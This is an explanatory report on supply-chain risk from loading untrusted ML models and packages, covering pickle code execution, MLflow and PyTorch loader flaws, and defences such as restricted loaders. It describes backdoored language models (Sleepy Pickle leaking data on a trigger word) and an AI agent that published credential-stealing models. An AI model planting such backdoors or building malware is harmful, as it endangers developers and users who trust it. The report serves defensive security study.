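# Client-side vulnerabilities in open-source machine learning software and the supply-chain risk they create

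## How models, data and packages reach a developer's machine

Open-source machine learning software trains and runs machine learning models, and its authors publish the code for anyone to use, change and build on. Users also share the models they train, so a developer who needs a language model will usually download one. A program's software supply chain is everything that other people contribute to it, including packages, models, data and the services that deliver them. A client-side vulnerability is a flaw at the receiving end of that chain, which takes effect when the victim's own program opens or processes something that an attacker has prepared. These flaws put ML clients at risk. An ML client is any machine or program that fetches and opens machine learning files, such as a data scientist's laptop or an unattended build job that downloads a model every night.

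### From the package to the loaded model

Suppose a developer wants to try out a language model on some company documents. They first need a package, a bundle of code that other programs can use, and it will almost certainly be for Python. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 survey by the data-science site Kaggle in which 88.3% of practitioners named Python as their main programming language. Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone with an account can publish. The developer can use one command to download transformers, the company Hugging Face's library for running and training models.

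That command also installs packages written by other people. PyPI Stats' *transformers* page lists nine required packages, including numpy for arithmetic on large arrays and pyyaml for reading settings files. It lists about seventy more as optional, including PyTorch, the framework that does the numerical work for many of these models. Many of these packages require others, which the installer also fetches.

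Next the developer picks a model from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. On the Hugging Face Hub, each model has a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. The developer loads the model with one line of Python that passes the repository's name to the library's `from_pretrained` or `pipeline` function. The library then downloads the configuration, weights and tokenizer, assembles the right architecture and returns a model ready for use, according to *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection*, by the security firm Pluto Security.

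The configuration is a short text file in JSON, a format for listing names and values. It gives the model's type and dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The library uses these entries to choose an architecture from its own code and build an empty network, which it then fills with the weights, the numbers that training produced. The weights account for nearly all of the download. The tokenizer contains the rules for splitting text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. The library keeps copies of these files in a local cache, so the next call may read everything from disk.

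Some repositories also contain Python code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that a configuration file could completely describe early neural networks because they used standard layers. If a researcher invents a new way for a model to keep track of word order, no standard layer exists for it, so the researcher has to publish the code that applies the weights along with the weights themselves. Otherwise, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. The repository of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains such a Python file, and a user who wants the library to run it must set a remote-code flag such as `trust_remote_code`.

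A developer who then wants to train the model further gets a dataset in much the same way. Hugging Face's separate library for this, datasets, had 37.1 million downloads a month in May 2026, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to transformers*.

All these files arrive as bytes, and a program has to deserialize them, which means rebuilding the stored objects in memory. How much can go wrong depends largely on the format. Digregorio and colleagues classify model formats by content, as self-contained or weights-only, and by representation, as data-based or code-based. A self-contained file holds everything needed to restore the model, while a weights-only file requires the user to supply the architecture separately. A data-based format stores a description or plain numbers, and the loader's own code determines what to build from them. A code-based format stores instructions for rebuilding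 the model, which the loader executes. Python's built-in format, pickle, is code-based because its files are small programs that run when loaded.

### Who wrote the files and who checked them

By the end of this exercise, the developer's machine holds files created by many different people. The table covers the case where the model and the dataset both come from the Hugging Face Hub.

| What arrives | Who wrote it | Who checked it on the way |
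|---|---|---|
| The transformers package | Hugging Face staff and outside contributors | The project's maintainers; PyPI has no human review before publication |
| Its dependencies | Separate teams and individuals for each package | Each package's own maintainers |
| Weights | Whoever uploaded the model, or trained the model it derives from | Automatic scans by the Hub |
| Configuration and tokenizer | The uploader, often by copying from an earlier model | The Hub's malware scan |
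| Custom Python code | The uploader | The Hub's malware scan, and the user, if the user reads it |
| Dataset | Whoever uploaded the dataset | The Hub's malware scan |

The Hub does more checking than its competitors. According to Digregorio and colleagues, it runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every uploaded file, lists suspicious modules in pickle files, and searches for passwords and keys that authors have accidentally left in. It also uses model scanners, tools that inspect model files for signs of malicious behaviour, from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Kaggle Models, another large hub, has no documented malware or pickle scanning of user uploads and relies mainly on the isolation of Kaggle's own cloud notebooks. That isolation does not protect anyone who downloads the model to a laptop. PyTorch Hub fetches models from the code-hosting site GitHub, using a script in the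 author's repository, rather than storing them itself. The PyTorch team maintains an official list to which authors can propose additions.

All of this is automated except PyTorch's list. With thousands of models arriving every day, Siddiq and colleagues consider manual review impractical and automated scanning insufficient. They also write that users trust the hub's default settings and take a high download count as a good sign, while the hub trusts authors to publish safely and authors expect the hub to verify and isolate what they upload. A file can therefore reach a user without anyone having read it.

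Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways an attacker can exploit models with custom code. The attacker may copy a harmless model, alter its code and publish the result as an improved version. The attacker may also steal a respected author's credentials and change the original model, which users may then trust because of the author's reputation. Or the attacker may tamper with the files in transit or in a cache, which compromises the user's copy but leaves the repository clean. A poisoned copy in a local cache can run again each time the model is loaded, even without a network connection. Some authors cause harm unintentionally, for instance when they leave unsafe start-up code in a model and somebody else later exploits it.

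Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026, and its *Hub documentation* listed over one million public datasets in mid-2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), reported on December 1 that the platform had gained about two million repositories in the first ten months of the year, which works out at more than 6,000 a day.

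Most of these repositories are rarely downloaded. The number of public models rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, but 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. These figures are from Hugging Face's summer report, as cited in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* on the business news site 华尔街见闻. They suggest that a malicious model uploaded at random will probably reach few victims. An attacker has much to gain, however, from taking over a popular repository, or from imitating one well enough to divert some of its traffic.

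The transformers library was downloaded 149.6 million times in 30 days in June 2026, and 2.34 billion times since it first appeared, according to pepy.tech's *transformers* page. An earlier count by PyPI Stats, from when version 5.4.0 was the newest, was 124.6 million a month. Both figures count downloads rather than people, and a build server that reinstalls the library for each run adds to the total each time. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025, which is a better guide to how many people an attacker could deceive. Build servers still matter because they are also ML clients and often hold credentials.

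### What a developer's machine holds

The worst common outcome of opening a malicious file is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program with the victim's permissions. Security advisories often describe this as running code "in the context of the current user". Even without administrator rights, the attacker's program can read anything the developer can read without typing a password.

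A machine learning developer's computer usually holds a lot of sensitive data. Pluto Security lists Amazon cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to connect to other computers), settings for Kubernetes (a system that runs programs across many servers), and the `.env` files in which projects keep database addresses and passwords. The computer may also hold tokens for paid services such as OpenAI, Stripe or Slack. Most of these are stored in ordinary files in well-known locations, because the developer's own tools have to find and read them without prompting the developer. The machine may also hold training data, research notebooks and weights that the company has never published.

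Copying all this takes a fraction of a second, and the attack often continues afterwards. The attacker can use the cloud credentials to get into the company's production systems and the SSH keys to get into other machines on its network. Security people call this lateral movement. The attacker can also alter start-up files so that the malicious program returns after a reboot. If the program runs in a build job, the attacker may also be able to reach the systems that store and release the company's software.

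Developers who publish models or packages also have publishing credentials worth stealing. A hub token with write access lets a thief change the developer's models, and a password for a package registry such as PyPI lets a thief release new versions of the developer's packages. A thief with either one can attack everyone who downloads that developer's work. Such a theft is one way that Siddiq and colleagues' hijacked-author scenario can happen, and it is a large part of why a single laptop can be a supply-chain problem.

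### Three sources of danger

Downloaded files can lead to a compromise for different reasons, and much of the confusion about machine learning security comes from treating those reasons as the same.

One kind of risk is an accidental flaw in a legitimate library. Zero Day Initiative's December advisory, *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), describes a function in transformers that converts checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, from one format to another. The function executed Python code using a string it had not properly validated, so anyone who converted a malicious checkpoint ran the attacker's code. Developers fix such a flaw by releasing a corrected version of the library.

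Some features run code by design. Pickle files can run programs, and `trust_remote_code` runs the code that comes with a model. Digregorio and colleagues use the phrase "arbitrary code execution is possible by design" for several of the loading methods that popular frameworks document. These behaviors aren't programming errors, so there is nothing to patch in the usual sense. Maintainers can change a default or offer a more restrictive loader, and users can avoid using the feature on files from strangers.

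A malicious artifact is a model or package that somebody publishes to attack whoever downloads it. Pluto Security mentions an example, the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which carried a program for stealing passwords and keys. The security firm HiddenLayer exposed it in 2026. Such artifacts may exploit a flaw or use a feature as its designers intended, but this one did neither and relied on people running a script in the repository. The remedy is for the hub to find and remove malicious artifacts.

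The distinction affects what gets recorded. A confirmed flaw in legitimate software normally receives a CVE, a public identifier made up of "CVE", a year and a number, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. It also receives a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For example, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes a way to make transformers run an attacker's code through a model's configuration file, and its score is 7.8, or "High". The score is calculated from answers to a fixed set of questions: whether the attacker needs an account on the target machine (no, in this case), whether the victim has to do something (yes), and how badly a successful attack would damage secrecy, correctness and availability (badly, on all three).

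Such records are useful but not always precise. OSV lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, while Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says it began in version 4.56.0 and requires an optional package. A larger limitation is that a list of CVEs is a poor measure of how dangerous it is to open downloaded files. Features that run code by design seldom receive a CVE because their maintainers do not regard them as flaws. A malicious model on a hub usually has none either, because there is no product to repair.

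A separate field of research studies attacks on a model's predictions. An attacker may add false examples to the training data so that a spam filter lets certain messages through, or alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Such attacks can do serious harm, but they do not by themselves let the attacker run a program on the developer's machine. They are outside the scope of this report, even when the poisoned model and the malicious file come from the same hub.

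## What separates a client-side flaw from a server-side one

An attacker triggers a server-side vulnerability by sending a request to a running service, such as a website or a database. Much of ordinary network security deals with these attacks. Firewalls restrict who can connect to a service, and logins restrict what a visitor can do there. Neither helps much when a developer inside the network downloads and opens a malicious file.

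### Four tests

MLflow, an open-source platform where teams record experiments and store trained models, has had both client-side and server-side flaws, so it is a convenient example for comparing the two.

*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August that attackers were using a flaw in MLflow servers, CVE-2026-64849, to steal credentials. MLflow can notify a web address when something changes, and has a function that tests the address. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), anyone could call this function without logging in. MLflow checked the original address but followed redirects without checking where they led, and returned the response to the caller. An attacker could therefore make the server read from its cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that supplies credentials to machines in that cloud. Version 3.15.0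 fixes the flaw.

HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) describes a client-side example. An attacker hides a malicious pickle in a model made with scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and uploads it to an MLflow server. The server only stores the file. When a colleague loads the model with MLflow's own function, the attacker's code runs on the colleague's machine.

| Test | CVE-2026-64849 (server-side) | The malicious pickle (client-side) |
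|---|---|---|
| Who starts the interaction? | The attacker, by connecting to MLflow | The victim, by loading a model |
| What carries the attack? | A request | A file |
| Whose permissions does the attacker gain? | The service's | Those of the person or job that loads the file |
| Does a firewall in front of the victim help? | Yes, if it keeps strangers away from MLflow | No, because the victim's machine fetches the file |

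The attacker with the pickle also contacts the MLflow server, but only to deliver the file, and a public hub would work just as well. Firewalls usually block connections from outside and allow those opened by users inside the network. A company can also filter outgoing traffic, which may stop stolen data from leaving, but it has to let models in if its developers are to use Hugging Face.

### JFrog's server-side examples

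JFrog, one of the companies whose scanners run on the Hugging Face Hub, divided its findings into server-side and client-side flaws. The first part of its *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024), published in November, reported 22 vulnerabilities in 15 machine learning projects and covered flaws in services. The second part, published in December, covered flaws in clients and in the handling of file formats that users consider safe.

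One of the server-side flaws was in Weave, a Weights & Biases toolkit for tracking applications built on language models. Weave's server lets users fetch files from one directory. The code checked that the requested path started in that directory, but not where it ended. Two dots in a file path mean "go up one level", so a user could leave the permitted directory and read any file on the machine, an attack called directory traversal. One of those files held access keys, potentially including an administrator's, which a user with few rights could use to become an administrator. Weights & Biases fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-7340, in version 0.50.8.

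ZenML Cloud is a paid service for running machine learning pipelines, which are automated steps that prepare data, train a model and publish it. Users could create a role in their own organisation and give it rights over somebody else's server, because the service did not check that the server belonged to that organisation. Someone with permission only to view a server could therefore take it over and read its stored secrets. ZenML promptly fixed the flaw, which has no CVE because it was in a hosted cloud service.

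Both attackers need an account before they start. A firewall would keep out strangers, but not an employee or a thief with an employee's password. The CVSS score for the Weave flaw reflects this. GitLab, a code-hosting company with a vulnerability database, lists the flaw as needing low privileges and no action by anyone else, while HiddenLayer marks its MLflow flaw as requiring the victim to do something.

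A flaw in Deep Lake, a database for AI data, is harder to classify as client-side or server-side. The function that downloads datasets from Kaggle inserted the dataset's name into an operating-system command without checking it, so if the name contained a second command, the machine ran that too. The maintainers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-6507, in version 3.9.11.

JFrog counts the Deep Lake flaw as server-side because the worst case is a web application that lets visitors enter dataset names. But Deep Lake is a library, and a developer can call the same function on a laptop. If the developer uses a malicious dataset name copied from an online tutorial, the flaw is client-side, because the developer starts the interaction, the attacker gains the developer's permissions, and a firewall does not help. OSV's *CVE-2024-6507* (2024) lists the flaw as needing no user interaction, which fits the web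 application but not the laptop.

### Machines that are both client and server

Some companies run a pipeline server that fetches the newest version of a model and makes it available to customers. If the model is malicious, the server runs the attacker's code as it loads the file. This is a client-side attack even though it happens on a server, because the server started the download, a file carried the attack, and a firewall would have let it through. JFrog describes this as a case in which the client is the service itself. The attacker gains the pipeline's permissions, which may include access to training data and the right to publish models.

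A flaw in a web page for importing models can be client-side or server-side, depending on who imports the model. JFrog lists H2O, a machine learning platform whose import function could run code hidden in a model, among its client-side cases. That is right if an employee downloads a model from a public hub and imports it. If the attacker can reach the import page and upload the model, the attack is server-side, and a login or a firewall might have prevented it. In both cases, a file carries the attack and the attacker gains the H2O server's permissions, so only the other two tests can distinguish them.

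A Jupyter notebook consists of a browser page, where the user writes code and reads the results, and a server that runs the code, often on the same laptop. If the results contain a script, the browser runs it. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) explains that JupyterLab, the current version of the interface, does not isolate such scripts from the rest of the page. A script can therefore do what the user can do there, including adding and running Python code. JFrog triggered this through a flaw in MLflow recipes, files that describe a training job. The attack is client-side because the user's own browser sends the final request to the server, after the user has opened the attacker's file. The damage happens wherever the Jupyter server runs, which may be a powerful shared machine.

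The same thing can happen without a file. By default, MLflow runs on the user's own computer and accepts connections only from that computer. OSV's *CVE-2025-14279* (2026) covers a flaw in versions up to 3.4.0 that lets a malicious website get around this restriction through DNS rebinding. DNS translates a site's name into a numerical address. The website first gives its real address, then changes the DNS record so that its name points to the visitor's own machine. As SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-14279* explains, the browser then sends the site's requests to the local MLflow server, which accepts them as legitimate. The site can then read, change and delete the user's experiments.

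MLflow fixed the flaw by checking the host name in each request. Its *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* dates this check to version 3.5.0. The faulty code was in a server and a request carried the attack, but a firewall in front of the laptop would not have stopped it, because the victim's browser made the connection from inside the firewall.

"Client" and "server" describe roles, and one machine can change roles many times a day. A server acts as a client whenever it fetches something and opens it, so a security team that inspects only laptops for client-side risk will miss the pipeline server. When the tests for classifying a flaw disagree, the most useful one is who starts the interaction, because that determines where a defence has to go. If the attacker starts it, the company can restrict who may connect, but if the victim does, the company has to control what its people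 and programs open and what permissions they have when they do.

### Inherent and implementation flaws

*From MLOps to MLOops*, which JFrog presented at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2024, examined six open-source platforms that automate machine learning operations (MLOps), the work of training, storing and serving models. JFrog divided the platforms' vulnerabilities into inherent vulnerabilities and implementation vulnerabilities.

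Inherent vulnerabilities come from the formats and processes a technology uses, as with pickle files. No patch or CVE alerts users to them, so, as JFrog puts it, "either you know about them or you don't". An implementation vulnerability is an ordinary coding mistake, such as the one in Weave's path check, which the maintainers can fix and should record.

Both client-side and server-side software can have inherent risks. Loading a pickle is an inherent risk on the client side. A pipeline platform has one on the server side because its purpose is to run the code that users submit, so its security depends on who can submit code. JFrog found in 2024 that Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, in their default configurations, let anyone who could reach them over the network run code.

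JFrog classifies a missing login as an implementation flaw, but maintainers do not always agree. Ray, a framework for spreading computation over many machines, received a CVE for accepting jobs from anyone. Its maintainers disputed the CVE, having stated in the documentation that Ray was not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. JFrog called this an unreasonable requirement that very few users could enforce.

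Ray was working as its maintainers designed it, and a properly configured firewall would have kept outsiders away. Their position was reasonable, but it assumes that every machine inside the network is trustworthy. If a data scientist loads a malicious model, the attacker has a program running inside the network and can submit jobs to Ray like anyone else. A client-side flaw thus lets an attacker get past the firewall that an open server depends on.

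A platform's design also affects how far an attacker can get. JFrog looked at two model-serving platforms, which let users query models over a network. In both, a user could upload a malicious model and run code in the container (a partly isolated environment) that loaded it. KServe isolated each model well enough that JFrog's code could not reach the others without a further flaw in the operating system. Seldon Core kept all its models in one container, so an attacker who uploaded a malicious model could alter or steal the rest.

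### From one laptop to everyone's models

A company usually keeps its approved models in a model registry, an internal server from which employees and programs fetch the current version. In the attack that JFrog describes, one compromised laptop leads to the registry, and the registry leads to everyone else:

1. The attacker publishes a malicious model on a public hub. A data scientist loads it, and the attacker's code runs with the data scientist's permissions.
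2. The code looks for the registry's password. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, users can keep theirs in environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) or in a file. The file is unencrypted, so the attacker's code can simply read it. If the registry has no login, the attacker can skip this step.
3. The attacker logs in to the registry. JFrog found that many machine learning services did not give users different roles, so that anyone with a login was effectively an administrator.
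4. The attacker adds malicious code to the stored models. An altered model can still make the same predictions as before, so its users may notice nothing.
5. Other data scientists, build jobs and production servers fetch the latest version as usual. The code runs on each of their machines, where it can look for more credentials.

The attack begins on the client side, moves to a server and then returns to clients. This works even if the registry has no programming errors, because every request comes from a valid account. The registry's users also have less reason to be cautious than they would on a public hub, because the model comes from their own company. An attacker who breaks into the registry directly, for example through the Weave flaw, can alter the models without first compromising a laptop.

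### What attackers have done so far

The full sequence is a demonstration. In *From MLOps to MLOops*, the slides for JFrog's Black Hat talk, Menashe presented it as an "ML Worm", a program that spreads from machine to machine through infected models.

A second team, IBM's X-Force Red, has demonstrated the theft of credentials on commercial platforms. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, describes the team's simulated attacks. In one, the team got into the network by phishing rather than with a malicious model, moved to a machine learning engineer's workstation and copied the engineer's Google Cloud access tokens. It used the tokens to download models from Vertex AI, Google's MLOps platform, but did not alter the models.

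Attackers have often targeted servers directly. JFrog cites research by the security firm Oligo showing that attackers had exploited Ray's missing login on thousands of machines exposed to the internet. The thefts from MLflow in August 2026 also exploited a server-side flaw. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 19.

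Attackers have also moved laterally inside a model hub. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* reported that the attackers behind the July 2026 dataset intrusion at Hugging Face collected cloud credentials and used them to reach other internal clusters, or groups of servers. They do not seem to have gone on to infect users. The Stack reported that Hugging Face found its published packages clean and saw no tampering with models or datasets.

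Attackers have also tried the first steps of JFrog's sequence. In November 2026, an AI agent published models on Hugging Face that steal credentials from anyone who loads them with the remote-code flag on, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The first model ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of another victim.

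None of these incidents included the later steps, in which an altered model in a company's registry infects the computers of people who load it. This is only weak evidence that such an attack has never happened, because it would take place inside a private network, and the company might not disclose it or even detect it.

### What has changed since 2024

MLflow's maintainers have since worked on the two weaknesses that matter most in JFrog's sequence, the registry's permissions and the code inside models. Version 3.13.0, announced on June 1 (Watanabe, 2026, *MLflow 3.13.0*), introduced roles that an administrator can define once and assign to many users. Previously, administrators had to grant permissions one resource at a time. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* lists read access as the default, so an ordinary user can download a colleague's model but needs a further grant to change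 it. Someone who stole a data scientist's password could then alter only the models that the data scientist maintains. That may still be enough for an attack, since colleagues expect new versions of those models.

These roles have no effect until an administrator turns on MLflow's login system, which is off by default. The system also starts with an administrator account whose password is printed in the documentation, so the company has to change it. Some packaged versions are stricter. Red Hat's *About MLflow* describes one in which Kubernetes has to authorise every request.

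A login system protects only the functions that check for a login. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* includes a flaw in MLflow's job submission, which lacked this check. If the administrator had enabled job execution and approved at least one type of job, anyone on the network could submit jobs without a password, even with the login system on.

The other change affects what happens when a user loads an altered model. According to MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format*, a company can configure MLflow since version 3.18.0 to refuse any model that would run its own code. An earlier setting covered only pickle files, and SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE* reported that one of MLflow's loaders did not apply it. The new setting permits model code by default so that existing models keep working.

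Databricks, which offers MLflow as a hosted service, skips most of these checks even if the customer turns them on. MLflow's maintainers say this is because Databricks stores models in a way that prevents unauthorised changes. That protects customers from outsiders who tamper with the files, but it offers less protection if someone steals the password of a user with permission to change the model, because the storage system would treat the thief's changes as authorised.

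## Model files that run code by design

The attack on a company's model registry relies on pickle's ability to run code. Pickle rebuilds objects by importing and calling functions, so an attacker can make it call harmful ones.

### How the pickle machine works

When a developer saves a model, Python's pickle module writes a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When somebody loads the file, a small interpreter in the same module carries out those instructions in order. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) call this interpreter the Pickle Machine in *PICKLEBALL*. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the most recently added item first.

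Most instructions do routine work, such as putting a number or a piece of text on the stack. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a model scanner, sorts the instructions that matter for security into three groups. Import instructions fetch a class or function by name from the Python packages on the machine. Invocation instructions call it, and alteration instructions change an existing object.

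The table traces a harmless file that rebuilds an ordered dictionary, a Python object that links names to values and preserves their order. This dictionary has one entry, which links "layers" to 12. The table omits the version number at the start of the file and some bookkeeping instructions.

| Step | Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL, with the name `collections OrderedDict` | Imports the class of that name | The class |
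| 2 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty list of arguments | The class, the empty list |
| 3 | REDUCE | Removes both, calls the class with those arguments and adds the result | An empty ordered dictionary |
| 4 | BINUNICODE, with the text "layers" | Adds the text | The dictionary, "layers" |
| 5 | BININT1, with the number 12 | Adds the number | The dictionary, "layers", 12 |
| 6 | SETITEM | Removes the top two items and stores them as an entry | The dictionary with its entry |
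| 7 | STOP | Returns the dictionary to the program that loaded the file | Nothing |

In the first two steps, a hostile file would instead name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. Step 3 would be the same, because the machine calls whatever function is on the stack. An attacker can add such a call to the pickle of a genuine model, and the model will still load and work as usual.

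Legitimate model files need these calls too. *Serialization semantics*, from PyTorch's documentation, explains that PyTorch keeps a model's trained values in a "state dict", an ordered dictionary that links the name of each part of the model to a tensor, or array of numbers. A saved state dict therefore starts much like the example. PyTorch stores the numbers as plain bytes in separate files inside a zip archive. The archive also contains a pickle called `data.pkl`, whose instructions have to call a function that turns the bytes back into tensors of the right shape.

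Other libraries define their own types of object, and pickle can save nearly all of them. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Python writes both into the file and makes the call when somebody loads it. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a class that saves only the name of a weights file and a function that reads the weights from that file. This flexibility made pickle convenient for machine learning, where researchers often invent new types of object, but it also prevents the loader from determining in advance which functions a legitimate file will need.

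Code that runs during loading can also alter the model itself. In June 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated such an attack, which it named Sleepy Pickle, in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*. The firm added instructions to a pickle containing GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI language model. When a user loaded the file, the instructions changed a small part of the weights so that the model claimed that drinking bleach cures flu. In two other demonstrations, the added code replaced one of the model's functions. One altered model recorded users' private data and revealed it when someone entered a secret word, and the other inserted malicious links into web page summaries.

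The Sleepy Pickle attack can work without stealing a password or contacting the attacker's server, so a firewall or an isolated environment may not stop it. The code alters the model's weights only in memory, so comparing the stored weights with the original won't reveal the change. However, the added instructions remain in the pickle file, and someone who inspects it could find them.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

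A restricted loader refuses every function or type that isn't on an approved list, or allowlist. PyTorch introduced one in version 1.13 in 2022, as the `weights_only` setting in its loading function, `torch.load`. According to PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the original list covered simple values such as numbers and text, lists and dictionaries, and PyTorch's own tensor types. The comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* also list the functions that rebuild tensors.

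The restriction takes effect at step 1 of the example, where ordinary pickle imports whatever the file names. With `weights_only` on, PyTorch checks the name against its list instead of importing it. `OrderedDict` is on the list, so the harmless file loads normally. A file that names a function for running commands produces an error before it can call the function.

At first, users had to turn the setting on. PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that the default would change, and since version 2.6 `torch.load` has used the restricted loader unless the caller chooses otherwise. Mikayla Gawarecki's *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the change to developers in November 2024, cites a recent attack in which an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance disrupted large training runs, partly by putting malicious code into checkpoints.

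The new default broke some existing programs. State dicts of ordinary tensors still load, but whole models saved as Python objects do not, nor do some NumPy arrays and custom tensor types. According to the error message, users can add the missing functions or types to the list or turn the restriction off, but should do so only if they trust the source. Somebody who has just downloaded a stranger's model may have little basis for that judgement.

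Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed something outside PyTorch's list. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

Some libraries turn the restriction off for their users. Kellas and colleagues describe flair, a text-analysis library whose models need types that PyTorch's list excludes. Its loading function disables `weights_only`, so anyone who follows the instructions for a flair model uses the unrestricted loader without choosing to. Hugging Face's scanner marked one popular flair model as suspicious. To establish that it was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code, which few users would do.

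### Deriving the list from a library's own code

PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, gives each library its own allowlist. A flair model needs different types from an image-recognition model, but both sets of types appear in the source code of the libraries concerned. PickleBall reads that code before anybody loads a model:

1. It starts with the class of object that the library's loading function should return.
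2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that the method returns to two lists, one of things a file may import and one of things it may call. It then examines the types of that function's arguments.
3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds it to the import list only, and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes (the pieces of data that each object of the class holds).
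4. It repeats this for every new class it finds, until there are none left.

Creating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes. PickleBall then replaces Python's usual pickle loader and enforces the lists. If a file imports something that isn't listed, PickleBall supplies a dummy object, which causes an error only if the program tries to use it. Models often contain leftover training information that isn't needed for predictions, and the dummy objects let many of these models load anyway.

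Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It stopped all the malicious models, but also prevented 51 of the benign ones (20.2%) from working. PyTorch's restricted loader also stopped all 84 malicious models, but refused 95 of the benign ones (37.7%). The 37.7% is much higher than the 15.4% in the survey of repositories, probably because the researchers chose libraries that add their own classes to PyTorch's. It doesn't measure the failure rate for models in general.

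Of the 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models, which detect objects in images. Kellas and colleagues attribute most of these to inconsistent names, which better software could handle. For instance, a YOLO file may call a class `models.common.Conv` when PickleBall's list has it under a longer name. Qin and colleagues offer a less encouraging explanation, that some YOLO models use potentially harmful functions such as `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. Adding such functions to the list would let more models load but would also help attackers.

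The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall's analysis software could read it properly. The lists PickleBall produces can permit much more than models use. Models made with the speech library huggingsound imported three things and called two of them, but PickleBall's lists permitted 767 imports and 61 calls. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions in a harmful way, which Kellas and colleagues leave as an open question. Their test doesn't settle it, because none of the 84 malicious files was designed to get past PickleBall. Of those files, 82 came from Hugging Face and the other two were designed to fool scanners.

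### Flaws in the restricted loader

PyTorch's restricted loader has had several flaws. In December 2024, JFrog described a way around it that used TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program that can run without Python. A malicious model in this format could call PyTorch's saving function to overwrite any file the user had permission to change. This worked even with `weights_only` on, but only when the user ran the model on some input. The attacker could write only pickle files, but could replace a pickle that another program would later load without restrictions. PyTorch's developers have since changed `torch.load` to refuse TorchScript files when `weights_only` is on.

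*Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2025, was about TorchScript. At Black Hat Asia in 2026, researchers demonstrated an attack in which a TorchScript file reached a memory flaw despite the `weights_only` setting, according to Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*.

CVE-2025-32434 concerned another file type, the tar archives in which early versions of PyTorch saved models. According to Alexander Lent's comment on Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a bug report for the Linux distribution Fedora, PyTorch could load these archives only in an unsafe way, and did so even if the user had turned on the safe setting, `weights_only`. Fedora's copy of the patch shows that `torch.load` now stops with an error if someone tries to open an old tar archive with that setting on.

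PyTorch included this repair in version 2.6.0, but many people were using older versions. In December 2025, eight months after the bug report, Lent was still proposing the patch for Fedora 42. The flaw also affected vLLM, a program for running language models. Its developers had tried to fix an unsafe call to `torch.load` by turning on `weights_only`. According to the security firm Corgea, the fix didn't work because vLLM's standard installation included PyTorch 2.5.1, in which that setting was not safe.

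The flaw reported in January 2026, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted loader itself. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes two missing checks. The loader didn't check that SETITEM, the instruction that adds an entry to the dictionary in step 6 of the example, was being used on a dictionary. Using it on another kind of object could corrupt the program's memory. The loader also didn't check that the amount of data in the archive matched the amount the file declared. An attacker who can corrupt memory in a controlled way may be able to run code without importing any forbidden functions. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw.

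An allowlist of functions can't prevent this kind of attack, because the harm comes from mistakes in how PyTorch handles permitted data. PyTorch's developers had already updated the documentation in October 2025 to warn that `weights_only` does not prevent denial-of-service attacks, which make a program crash or stop responding, and that memory corruption might still be possible.

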